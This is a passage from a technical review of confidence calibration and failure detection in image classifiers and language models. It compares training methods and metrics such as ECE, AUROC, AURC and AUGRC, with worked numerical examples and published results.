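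There was also an empirical reason to try flat minima. Late in training, the AUROC of a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 fell while its accuracy kept rising. Stopping early would have preserved the higher AUROC but left the model considerably less accurate. Flat minima were already known to reduce a similar kind of overfitting in networks trained to resist adversarial attacks.

They tested two ways of finding flat minima. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights from different points in training:

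θ_avg ← (n · θ_avg + θ) / (n + 1)

Here θ is the current set of weights and n is the number of sets already in the average. Zhu and colleagues started from the network at epoch 120 of 200 and raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles, so that training reached different good solutions. The average tends to lie in the middle of the region that contains them, where the loss is flatter. Averaging produces a single network, which takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

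Sharpness-aware training looks for flatness at every step. It minimises the worst loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε)

Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so the method approximates it:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
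3. Compute the gradient again at this worse point.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

This roughly doubles the computation for each training step. Zhu and colleagues also combined the two methods by averaging the weights from sharpness-aware updates.

### Correctness ranking loss

Correctness ranking loss, which Moon and colleagues introduced in 2020, targets the ranking directly, whereas flat-minima methods affect it indirectly. The loss uses a record of how often the network has classified each training image correctly so far in training. An image that the network got right in most earlier passes is probably easy, so it should get a higher confidence than one the network often got wrong.

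Let c be the share of earlier passes in which the network got an image right, and κ its current confidence. For a pair of images with cᵢ > cⱼ, the extra loss is

max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ))

Suppose the network got one image right in 90% of earlier passes and another in 60%. The loss is zero only if its confidence on the first is at least 0.30 higher than on the second. If the confidences are 0.99 and 0.95, the loss is 0.26, and training pushes the two confidences apart.

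This record is useful because a large network eventually classifies nearly all its training images correctly. By then, it makes few mistakes from which to learn what an error looks like, but the record still separates easy images from hard ones.

The extra loss depends only on the difference between two confidences. Lowering both by 0.05 leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't push the network toward any particular average confidence. Any improvement in overall calibration is a side effect of better separation or of how the extra loss interacts with the standard loss.

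### The results

Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on the same networks they had used to test calibration methods. Each cell gives AUROC first and ECE second, both in percent:

| Dataset and network | Standard | Correctness ranking | Weight averaging | Sharpness-aware | Both flat-minima methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet110 | 90.76 / 4.14 | 92.86 / 1.65 | 93.69 / 1.33 | 93.73 / 1.86 | 93.76 / 0.50 |
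| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.24 / 2.71 | 94.24 / 0.44 | 95.31 / 1.22 | 95.10 / 1.58 | 95.43 / 0.43 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 85.00 / 15.71 | 86.32 / 10.96 | 86.86 / 5.38 | 86.38 / 10.58 | 87.24 / 3.41 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.75 / 7.19 | 88.77 / 3.93 | 89.23 / 7.61 | 88.82 / 4.97 | 89.53 / 6.07 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvMixer | 86.28 / 7.42 | 87.59 / 3.99 | 86.56 / 6.29 | 87.11 / 7.96 | 88.04 / 6.40 |

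Every method raised AUROC in every row, and most also lowered ECE. The combined method had the highest AUROC throughout. On corrupted images, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, the CIFAR-10 ResNet110 had an AUROC of 79.45% after standard training, 82.54% with correctness ranking loss and 84.72% with both flat-minima methods.

The combined method lowered the confidence of wrong predictions but, unlike the calibration methods, left that of right ones about where it was.

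Better separation of errors from correct predictions can also cause better calibration, even when only the errors' confidence changes. Suppose an overconfident network is right 94% of the time, and the average confidence of its errors falls from 0.85 to 0.60 while the confidence of its correct predictions stays the same. Its overall average confidence falls by 0.06 × 0.25, or 1.5 percentage points.

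### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains several networks separately, each from different random starting weights, and averages their probabilities. Suppose five networks sort images into cats and dogs. On a clear photograph, they might all give "cat" 0.95, for an average of 0.95. On a difficult one, three might give "cat" 0.90 and two might give "dog" 0.90, so the average for "cat" is 0.58. Each network is confident, but their disagreement shows that the image is hard. An ensemble can therefore reorder predictions in ways that rescaling one network could not. Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles came closer to the ideal ranking than the other methods they tested.

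The effect of ensembling on calibration depends on how well calibrated the member networks are. On any input, the ensemble's top probability can't exceed the average of its members' top probabilities, and it is lower when they disagree. This helps if the members are overconfident, but can make the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated. Suppose each member has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence of 0.80, while the ensemble has an accuracy of 83%. The ensemble's average confidence is at most 0.80, so its ECE is at least 3%. Such an ensemble could be better at finding errors than its members but less well calibrated.

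Like an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout averages several predictions, but it takes less compute because it runs one network many times, switching off different units at random. Galil and colleagues found that it worsened the ranking, lowering AUROC for all 11 networks they tested (from 86.76% to 85.02% for VGG16, for example). They also replaced the top probability with entropy as the confidence measure, so it isn't certain that the repeated runs caused the drop.

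### Training on the risk-coverage curve

Another option is to build the training loss from AURC, which we can write as a weighted count of errors. Sort n predictions from most to least confident, and let errorᵢ be 1 if the i-th prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then

AURC = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ · errorᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n

An error at the top of the ranking has a large weight because it counts at every threshold. In the first example of cats, dogs and toads, the three errors were in positions 1, 7 and 9 of nine. Their weights are 2.83, 0.38 and 0.11, so the most confident error accounts for 85% of the total of 3.32. Dividing that total by nine gives the AURC of 0.37.

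A network can't train on this formula directly, because each error is either 0 or 1 and gives no gradient. The usual solution is to replace the error with a smooth loss, such as −log p for the true class, and keep weights based on the ranking, so that a high-confidence mistake counts far more than a low-confidence one. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that minimising AURC is equivalent to minimising the expected penalty for a system that incurs a fixed penalty for abstaining and a larger one for accepting a wrong answer.

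AURC doesn't measure calibration, but the smooth loss depends on the actual probabilities, so training on it can change ECE. If both AURC and ECE improve, the gain could come from the weights, the smooth loss or higher accuracy.

### Is calibration the cause?

Zhu and colleagues cut the ECE of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.14% to 0.50%, and its AUROC rose by three points from 90.76%. The lower ECE can't have produced the higher AUROC by itself, because rescaling the standard network's scores with a strictly increasing curve could also have lowered its ECE without changing its AUROC. The three-point gain must come from a change in the order of the predictions.

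The results in the table support this. For WideResNet on CIFAR-100, weight averaging raised AUROC by about 1.5 points while ECE got slightly worse. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2024 extension, AUROC rose from 88.50% to 89.69% and ECE stayed at 7.10%. The two measures also come apart when we compare methods:

- For WideResNet on CIFAR-10, correctness ranking loss and the combined flat-minima method had almost the same ECE (0.44% and 0.43%), but their AUROC differed by 1.2 points.
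- For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 in the 2024 runs, sharpness-aware training and the combined method had almost the same AUROC (94.15% and 94.07%), but the ECE of the first was more than five times as high (2.55% and 0.45%).

Accuracy doesn't explain the main result, though it could also affect failure detection because a more accurate network makes different mistakes. In the 2024 runs, the combined method raised the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 90.13% to 94.07%, while accuracy barely moved, from 94.30% to 94.36%. Accuracy did change in other cases. With weight averaging, for example, WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 80.76% to 82.00%, so that comparison holds calibration fixed but not accuracy.

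A clean test of whether calibration helps detect errors would change only the calibration and keep the network and its predictions the same. Temperature scaling comes close to this, and Zhu and colleagues found that it gave almost no gain in error detection. At best, it raised the AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 90.76% to 90.88%.

It is harder to test whether *training* for calibration can teach a network to recognise its errors. The experiment would compare networks with the same design, data, training time and starting weights, varying only the strength of a term that rewards calibration. Accuracy would have to stay the same, preferably along with the individual predictions. The experiments by Zhu and colleagues don't isolate this effect, because flat-minima training changes more than the network's calibration. Their tests of calibration methods come closer, although label smoothing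 and mixup also change the labels. The results of those tests were mostly negative.

The joint gains most plausibly have a common cause. Methods that reduce overfitting may bring a network's confidence closer to the true chance of being right on each input, which would improve both calibration and failure detection. Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a similar theoretical argument, based on a bound that links flatness to a network's average loss on new data. The bound does not directly cover the order of confidence scores, so it supports the explanation but does not prove it.

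### A case from invoice processing

The difference between rescaled and newly learned confidence also matters when a company wants to automate more work. At Basware, an invoicing software company, a system that extracts data from invoices increased its coverage from 65.6% to 73.2% with no increase in the error rate.

Rescaling all the scores with one strictly increasing curve is unlikely to produce such a gain, because it keeps the cases in the same order. The next 7.6% of cases have lower confidence than those already accepted, so adding them would normally raise the overall error rate. The rate would stay the same only if the added cases were no more error-prone than the rest, which would mean the original score ranked cases poorly in that range.

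A new ranking could come from a second model that learns to predict extraction errors from additional information, or from rescaling each field's scores separately. If the system were overconfident about dates and underconfident about totals, separate rescaling would move totals up the ranking and dates down. The coverage figures fit either explanation. To distinguish them, one could rescale the old scores field by field and measure coverage at the same error rate. Any further gain would have to come from what the second model learned.

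## How does the choice of metric change the answer?

Different metrics can lead to opposite conclusions about the same predictions. A confidence score with an ECE of zero can still be higher for errors than for correct predictions, and two standard measures of error detection can rank the same two scores in opposite order. A study's result also depends on what it held fixed.

### Opposite errors in one bin

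Suppose a classifier makes 200 predictions with confidence above 0.8. It gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.82 and gets 92 right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.98 and gets 88 right. The classifier is underconfident by 0.10 on the first group and overconfident by 0.10 on the second.

The ECE of the same predictions can change with the choice of bins. In one example, a single bin from 0.8 to 1.0 has an average confidence and accuracy of 0.90, so the ECE is 0, but splitting the bin at 0.9 raises it to 0.10. The AUROC is 0.44 in both cases, slightly worse than chance. A perfectly calibrated score can't rank worse than chance, but a score with an ECE of zero can, because its average confidence only has to match accuracy within each bin.

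Merging bins can lower the ECE for a given set of predictions but never raise it. ECE values from studies with different bins are therefore not comparable. Galil and colleagues used 15 bins, as Guo and colleagues had, which makes those two sets of results easier to compare.

### Sample size and accuracy

Narrow bins hide less miscalibration but contain fewer predictions, so chance alone can create gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and every prediction in a bin has a confidence of 0.80. With 10 predictions in the bin, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.80 by about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 predictions, it will differ by about 0.01. Because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, these differences add up instead of cancelling, and even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets an ECE above zero.

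The size of this bias is easiest to work out for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. In each bin, the expected squared gap is the true squared gap plus the sampling variance of the average difference between confidence and outcome. That variance is inversely proportional to the number of predictions in the bin. Weighting the bin by its share of all n predictions cancels the bin size, which leaves

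bias = (1/n) Σₘ [αₘ(1 − αₘ)(1 − 2δₘ) + vₘ]

Here αₘ is the true accuracy in bin m, vₘ is the variance of its confidence scores, and δₘ is the average confidence of its correct predictions minus that of its incorrect ones. In narrow bins, vₘ and δₘ are close to zero, so each bin adds about αₘ(1 − αₘ)/n to the bias. Doubling the number of bins therefore roughly doubles the bias.

In the formula, the bias also depends on accuracy through the product α(1 − α), which is 0.24 at an accuracy of 0.60 and 0.0475 at 0.95. With 1,000 predictions and 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier with an accuracy near 0.60 in every bin would have an expected squared error of 0.0036, or 6% after taking the square root. At an accuracy near 0.95, the figure would be 2.7%. The second classifier looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Galil and colleagues chose ECE partly because binning keeps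 overall accuracy from affecting ECE the way it affects the Brier score, but this holds only approximately in a finite test set.

On large test sets, the bias matters only when ECE is very small. If 50,000 predictions fill 15 bins evenly and accuracy is near 0.80 in each, a perfectly calibrated classifier would still have an ordinary ECE of about 0.55%. The best-calibrated of the 523 ImageNet models had an ECE of 0.54%. The exact figure for a perfectly calibrated classifier depends on how its predictions fill the bins, but differences between models with ECEs this small may be mostly noise.

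### One class or all of them

The ECE in most of these studies is top-label ECE, which measures calibration only for the class the model chose. All-class versions also include the other probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 photographs the same probabilities, 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for toad, and the photographs show 66 cats, 10 dogs and 24 toads. Top-label calibration is perfect, even though the probabilities for dog and toad are both wrong by 0.14.

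Top-label ECE is enough for failure detection. A system that uses the full list of probabilities, for instance to decide which second diagnosis to rule out, needs the all-class version. The two versions are on different scales. With 1,000 classes, an ECE averaged over classes can't exceed 0.002, because the probabilities for each image add up to one. A value of 0.001, which would be excellent for top-label ECE, would therefore be terrible for the class-averaged version.

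### Alternatives to plain ECE

Researchers have proposed many replacements, and Galil and colleagues mention several of them, but they kept the plain version because it is so widely accepted. The main options each address one of the problems above:

- Bins with equal numbers of predictions avoid nearly empty bins, though a bin can still hide opposite errors.
- A debiased estimate subtracts the expected noise from each squared gap. For a bin with observed accuracy a and k predictions, that is about a(1 − a)/(k − 1).
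- Kernel estimates have no bin edges. They average over neighbouring scores, but someone still has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to use.

A sensible minimum when reporting ECE is to use equal-count bins, correct for noise on small test sets, repeat the calculation with a different number of bins, and report accuracy alongside ECE. If the ranking of two models changes with the number of bins, the data don't show which is better calibrated. Even with these corrections, ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence scores detect its errors.

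### Ten predictions and two errors

Metrics for failure detection also give conflicting results. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten predictions right, and two confidence scores each rank those predictions from most confident (rank 1) to least confident (rank 10). The two errors are at ranks 1 and 10 under Score X, and at ranks 4 and 5 under Score Y.

| Metric | Score X (errors at 1 and 10) | Score Y (errors at 4 and 5) | Better score |
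|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC ↑ | 0.50 | 0.375 | X |
| AURC ↓ | 0.303 | 0.194 | Y |
| E-AURC ↓ | 0.272 | 0.163 | Y |
| AUGRC ↓ | 0.110 | 0.130 | X |
| Coverage at 85% accuracy ↑ | 90% | 30% | X |
| Coverage at 95% accuracy ↑ | 0% | 30% | Y |

**AUROC** is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one ranks higher. Here there are 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. Score X orders 8 of them correctly, all involving the error at rank 10. Score Y orders only 6 correctly, because just three right predictions rank above each error.

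**AURC** averages the error rate among accepted predictions over all ten thresholds. Score X's first accepted prediction is wrong, so its error rate starts at 1, falls through 1/2 and 1/3 to 1/9, then rises to 2/10 when the tenth prediction is also wrong. Score Y has no errors at its first three thresholds. By the earlier formula, an error adds 0.293 to AURC at rank 1, 0.110 at rank 4 and 0.010 at rank 10. As the test set grows, an error at the top counts for more relative to one in the middle. Among 10,000 predictions, the most confident error counts about 14 times as much as one halfway down.

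Ranking predictions at random would give an expected AURC of 0.20, the error rate. Score Y's AURC is slightly better than that, but its AUROC is clearly worse than chance.

**E-AURC** is AURC minus the value for a perfect order. Geifman and colleagues, who introduced both measures, derived an approximation for that value:

best AURC ≈ r + (1 − r) · ln(1 − r), where r is the error rate

The formula gives 0.0480 for their CIFAR-100 network, and the exact sum is 0.04802. The formula is much less accurate on ten predictions, so the table uses the exact value of 0.031.

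The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of accuracy but removes only part of it. A random score has an AURC equal to the error rate r, so its E-AURC is −(1 − r) · ln(1 − r). That is 0.049 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.250 for one with 70%, although the scores are equally uninformative and AUROC would be 0.50 for both. The normalised AURC that Cattelan and Silva used fixes this problem by dividing E-AURC by its value for a random order.

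**AUGRC** is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposed it as a replacement for AURC. It divides the number of accepted errors by *all* predictions, not only the accepted ones:

generalised risk = (number of accepted errors) / n

Averaging this over all thresholds gives AUGRC. An error at rank t adds (n − t + 1)/n², which for n = 10 falls in equal steps from 0.10 at rank 1 to 0.01 at rank 10. (The paper's appendix gives n − t − 1, but a direct count gives n − t + 1.) Among 10,000 predictions, an error at the top of the confidence ranking counts only about twice as much as an error halfway down.

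For large test sets, AUGRC depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

AUGRC is the probability that a randomly drawn prediction is wrong and still passes a threshold set by the confidence of a second randomly drawn prediction. Traub and colleagues describe it as the probability that both predictions are wrong or that a wrong one outranks a right one, but that probability is twice the AUGRC. On the ten predictions, the formula gives 0.100 and 0.120, each 0.01 below the direct count, and this difference disappears as the test set grows.

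**Coverage at a required accuracy** is the largest share of inputs that a system can answer while keeping its accuracy at or above a target. It is the most direct measure for someone who knows the target, but the results in the table depend heavily on what that target is. At 85%, the system can answer nine of ten inputs using Score X and only three using Score Y. At 95%, it can't answer any using Score X.

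A small change in the target can also change this metric sharply. Score X reaches an accuracy of 88.9% at best, so raising the target from 88% to 89% cuts its coverage from 90% to zero. Measuring coverage on the test set also assumes that the user already knows the right threshold, but in practice it has to be chosen using other labelled data. Jaeger and colleagues tested thresholds chosen on validation images from CIFAR-100, with a target error rate of 15%. The error rate stayed close to the target on ordinary test images but exceeded it on corrupted ones.

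### Two models for the stock market

Galil and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with two models that predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. The following values come from those descriptions, with the Brier score calculated for the event "this prediction is right":

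| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE ↓ | 0 | 0.40 | A |
| Brier score ↓ | 0.048 | 0.160 | A |
| AURC ↓ | 0.05 | 0.23 | A |
| AUGRC ↓ | 0.025 | 0.18 | A |
| E-AURC ↓ | 0.049 | 0 | B |
| AUROC ↑ | 0.50 | 1.00 | B |
| Coverage at 99% accuracy ↑ | 0% | 40% | B |

An investor who acts only when Model B outputs 0.6 never makes a mistake, while an investor using Model A has no way to avoid its 5% of errors. Galil and colleagues conclude that ECE, the Brier score, NLL and AURC do not reflect Model B's advantage.

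Model A scores better on these metrics for different reasons. Model B does worse on ECE and the Brier score because of the confidence values it reports. If we replaced 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which we could do using a small labelled sample, both of its scores would fall to zero. Model B would then tie with Model A on ECE and beat it on the Brier score. The replacement wouldn't change AURC, which is better for Model A because Model A makes far fewer errors overall.

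Whether that preference is a failure depends on the relative size of gains and losses. If a right prediction earns one unit and a wrong one loses one, Model A earns 0.90 units per stock and Model B earns 0.40. Model B is the better choice only if a loss is more than 11 times as large as a gain. Neither AURC nor AUROC takes the size of gains and losses into account.

Small technical choices also change the numbers in this example. With three equal bins instead of 15, both of Model B's confidence values fall into the middle bin and its ECE drops from 0.40 to 0.08. Its AURC is 0.23 if we accept tied predictions in random order, but 0.18 if we draw a straight line across the ties on the risk-coverage curve. Jaeger and colleagues use the straight line, and they also found faults in two earlier programs that compute AURC. One treated tied predictions as separate decisions, which added noise, and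 the other ended the curve too early, which favoured some methods.

The same conflict occurs between real models. With the plain softmax, EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC on ImageNet than the Vision Transformer ViT-B/32-SAM. But Galil and colleagues found that the transformer exceeds 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%, while EfficientNet-V2-XL never does.

### One test for many kinds of failure

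AUROC can also mislead when a method changes the classifier as well as the confidence score, because it can improve while the classifier makes more errors. For example, a classifier might make 900 right predictions and 100 errors, with an AUROC of 0.80. A new training method produces a classifier with 800 right predictions and 200 errors. Half of the errors are as hard to detect as before, and the other half receive lower confidence than every right prediction. AUROC rises to 0.90 even though the number of errors has doubled, while AUGRC worsens from 0.023 to 0.036.

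Jaeger and colleagues made this argument against evaluating methods by AUROC alone. They observed that four research communities worked on detecting a classifier's failures, but each used its own tests and they had rarely compared their methods with one another's. Researchers studying misclassification used AUROC, those studying selective classification used risk and coverage, and those studying uncertainty used scores such as NLL. Researchers studying out-of-distribution detection tested whether a method could recognise unusual inputs, regardless of whether the classifier got them wrong.

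Their protocol compares all methods by AURC, with the same architecture and, with some exceptions, the same training. It covers six image datasets and several sources of error:

- ordinary test images from the same source as the training data
- images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity
- new variations of known classes, such as unfamiliar breeds of an animal or tissue samples from other hospitals
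- images of classes that the network never saw in training.

The classifier can't be right about an image from an unknown class, so every such image counts as an error. This part of the test leaves out wrong predictions on known classes so that the result reflects how well a method catches images from unknown classes.

The table shows part of the results for convolutional networks, with AURC multiplied by 1,000. The wildlife pictures come from automatic cameras, and the tissue images are used to detect tumours. In the last column, CIFAR-100 networks also received images of unknown classes from Tiny-ImageNet.

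| Confidence score | Wildlife | Tissue | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-100, unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.3 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 289 | 321 |
| Softmax averaged over dropout runs | 52.6 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 269 | 318 |
| Largest logit | 90.2 | 10.1 | 87.6 | 312 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 290 | 285 |
| DeepGamblers | 101 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 311 | 291 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 327 | 338 |

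The last three methods learn a confidence score during training. ConfidNet adds a network that predicts the probability of the true class, DeepGamblers adds an output for abstaining, and DeVries and Taylor's method adds an output for confidence. None consistently outperformed the softmax. Jaeger and colleagues report that the softmax, with or without dropout, was best or close to best everywhere except on unknown classes, where methods from out-of-distribution detection often did better.

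"Close to the best" overstates how well the plain softmax did on the tissue images. ConfidNet had half its AURC with the same accuracy of 94.0%, so ConfidNet's ranking was better. However, results on this dataset varied a lot between runs, and Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten of them.

The protocol also changed the result for ConfidNet. The original paper reported that ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But training with dropout made the classifier more accurate, 75.5% against 73.3% on CIFAR-100. AURC includes the effect of that gain, and the dropout softmax had the better AURC on both datasets as a result.

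Galil and colleagues count the same property against AURC. They argue that it is a poor guide for designing better confidence scores because an improvement in AURC could come from either better ranking or better accuracy. They prefer AUROC and coverage at a required accuracy for comparing hundreds of models with very different error rates. Both positions are right for their own purposes, because a user choosing a complete system cares about every undetected error, while a researcher asking whether calibration improves ranking needs to keep accuracy out of the result.

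### Replacing AURC

Traub and colleagues, several of whom belong to the same group, proposed AUGRC in 2024 to replace AURC, the metric the group had recommended earlier. They still want to judge accuracy and ranking together, but they object to how much weight AURC gives to a few very confident errors. They require, among other things, that a metric improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. AURC fails this requirement in the ten-prediction example, where it rates the score with the lower AUROC as better even though accuracy is equal. AUGRC always meets the requirement if ranking is measured by AUROC.

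Traub and colleagues found a real case on CIFAR-10, where DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC than entropy averaged over dropout runs but a worse AURC. The DeepGamblers classifier made 446 errors, and a handful of the most confident ones caused most of the harm to its AURC. When they looked at those images, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels, so AURC had partly measured mistakes in the test set.

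They then ranked 13 confidence scores by both metrics on the six datasets. To check that the differences weren't due to chance, they repeated the ranking on 500 random resamples of each test set. The three best methods differed between the metrics on five of the six datasets. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, DeepGamblers ranked 8th under AURC and 3rd under AUGRC.

These changes in rank can exaggerate the practical difference between methods. On BREEDS, a dataset of broad ImageNet categories, plain softmax ranked 4th under AUGRC with a value of 0.00686, and dropout entropy ranked 9th with 0.00698. The difference is one additional undetected error in about 8,000 predictions, averaged over all thresholds.

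Some of the changes in ranking also came from tuning. In the main comparison, training settings were selected separately for each metric, and the entropy score of a DeepGamblers network ranked 7th on BREEDS under AURC and 2nd under AUGRC. When AUGRC was used to select the settings for both, the score ranked 1st under AURC and 2nd under AUGRC. But the move from 8th to 3rd place on CIFAR-10 was the same either way.

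AUGRC is open to objections too. It averages over all coverages, including those at which nobody would run the system. In the ten-prediction example, someone who needs 95% accuracy should choose Score Y, but Score X has the better AUGRC. AUGRC also penalizes confident errors lightly, which helps when they are labelling mistakes but is a drawback when they are real, because a strict threshold still lets them through. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the average to a relevant range of coverages, as Galil and colleagues do for AURC.

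AUGRC also sets how much accuracy counts relative to ranking. At an accuracy of 90% and an AUROC of 0.85, raising accuracy by one percentage point improves AUGRC as much as raising AUROC by 0.024. This weighting need not match how much each matters in a particular hospital or bank, so accuracy and AUROC are worth reporting separately as well.

The main finding also holds under AUGRC, where no method consistently beat the softmax. At least one result on training for calibration holds too. Putting the 2024 figures of Zhu and colleagues for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 into the formula gives an AUGRC of 0.0069 after standard training and 0.0083 with mixup, so mixup still did worse.

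### Design choices that decide the verdict

When a study compares scores for a single fixed classifier, most of the disagreement between metrics disappears. AURC, E-AURC and normalised AURC always rank the scores in the same order, because they differ only by constants. AUROC and AUGRC also agree with each other on a large test set. The choice between these two groups depends on how much the most confident errors should count. A strictly increasing recalibration does not change any of the five metrics.

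Results can depend on which classifiers a study includes. When Jaeger and colleagues tested dropout on the wildlife photographs, averaging the softmax over dropout runs improved AURC (×1,000) from 62.3 to 52.6 for the convolutional network but worsened it from 86.1 to 113 for the Vision Transformer.

In both cases, accuracy improved or worsened along with AURC, rising from 76.2% to 77.4% for the convolutional network and falling from 72.8% to 68.0% for the transformer. The AURC figures alone therefore don't show whether dropout changed how well the networks ranked their errors. To determine that, a study has to either keep the predictions the same or report accuracy and ranking separately.

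Researchers also have to decide how to treat the baseline. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the usual 32-bit format a two-class softmax rounds to exactly 1 once the gap between the logits passes about 17. All predictions beyond that point tie, and the order among them is lost. In the 64-bit format this happens only at a gap of about 37. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on the same networks:

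| Network and dataset | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 85.85% | 94.90% |
| Vision Transformer, BREEDS | 88.88% | 94.35% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 90.10% | 90.29% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 93.73% | 93.73% |

A nine-point difference is larger than most of the gains that new methods report. Jaeger and colleagues recommend computing the softmax in 64-bit precision or scaling the logits by a temperature first. A temperature above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits, so fewer scores round to 1. If a study compares an unscaled 32-bit softmax with a temperature-scaled one, some of the improvement in ranking may therefore come from avoiding the rounding rather than from calibration.

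When rounding isn't a problem, the effect of temperature scaling on the baseline depends on the network. Traub and colleagues included temperature-scaled scores in their comparison, and on CIFAR-100 the AUGRC was 0.0546 for the plain softmax and 0.0548 after scaling. Scaling has a larger effect on ImageNet, where Galil and colleagues plotted the fitted temperature of 523 models against the change in AUROC. Models whose ranking improved tended to have a temperature below 1, and those with a temperature above 1 tended to get worse. This supports the earlier explanation that results on temperature scaling conflict because calibration helps the ranking mainly when a network is underconfident.

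A new method can look better than it is if the study compares it with the raw softmax of an underconfident network. A fair comparison would tune the baseline's temperature on the same held-out data, for the metric the study reports.

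## Do language models show the same gap between calibration and error detection?

Language models show the same gap. A model's confidence can match its accuracy on average and still be useless for identifying which answers are wrong, and a badly calibrated score can detect errors better than a well-calibrated one. Training that rewards calibrated confidence has usually improved both calibration and error detection, but the size of one improvement is a poor predictor of the other. In a few tests, error detection got worse while calibration improved.

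The same language model answer can have several confidence scores, and the choice between them can matter more for error detection than calibration does.

### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the product of these probabilities over the answer is one possible confidence score. When the task has a fixed list of labels, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides each label's product by the sum of the products for all the labels. Suppose a model gives "sports" a probability of 0.30, the other news categories 0.10 between them, and the remaining 0.60 to words that aren't categories. The normalised confidence in "sports" is then 0.30 divided by 0.40, or 0.75.

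This division can change the ranking because the share on irrelevant words varies between inputs. When Gemma-3-4B answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, normalising raised its AUROC from 0.457 to 0.788, but it made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B.

Token probabilities are harder to interpret in free text, where many wordings can be right. If a translation model gives two equally good synonyms a probability of 0.45 each, the word it picks scores only 0.45, although the model is almost sure to pick a correct one. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) describes such probabilities as certainty among alternatives rather than correctness. Reasoning models have the opposite problem. They typically settle on an answer while reasoning, so the tokens of the final answer get high probabilities even if the reasoning was poor.

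A second method asks the model, once it has answered, whether the answer is correct, and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Kadavath and colleagues introduced an early version of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to Xie and colleagues, that version used the raw probability, and its calibration improved considerably when the prompt included more worked examples.

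The model can also state its confidence in words or as a number. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but the numbers tend to bunch together. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to maths problems from three models. Fewer than 5% of the answers came with a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also got high numbers.

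Finally, one can ask the model the same question several times and use the agreement among its answers as the confidence. If four of five answers are the same, the confidence is 0.8. Sampling five answers takes five times the computation, and the method needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. It also gives a confidence of 1 to a mistake that the model makes every time.

These scores can disagree. Marashian and colleagues compared token-level signals with stated confidence in translations from English into five languages, in which human annotators had marked the errors. They found little or no correlation between the two kinds of score. For Llama3-70B, entropy over the possible next tokens was the best calibrated signal, with an ECE of 0.05, while a number that the model stated for each word had an ECE of 0.24. Yet the stated number found errors slightly better, with an F1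 score of 0.16 against 0.13. (F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens flagged. Both values are low.)

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) credits Xiong and colleagues (2024) with distinguishing a language model's calibration from its error detection, which they called failure prediction, and with recommending that researchers report both.

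### What counts as a correct answer

Computing ECE or AUROC requires knowing which answers were right. For an image classifier, a program compares the predicted label with the correct one, but grading open-ended text requires deciding whether, for example, "Harry Sinclair Lewis" matches the reference answer "Sinclair Lewis". Some studies require an exact match, some check mathematical answers symbolically, and some use a second language model as the grader.

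Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and its AUROC is 0.80. A strict grader rejects every wrong answer, but it also rejects one in ten right answers because of their wording, regardless of the model's confidence. Measured accuracy is then a tenth lower than true accuracy at every confidence level, so the model looks overconfident, with an ECE of 0.08.

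AUROC falls as well, because 80 of the 280 rejected answers are really right. If the grader's mistakes don't depend on confidence once we know whether the answer is right, then

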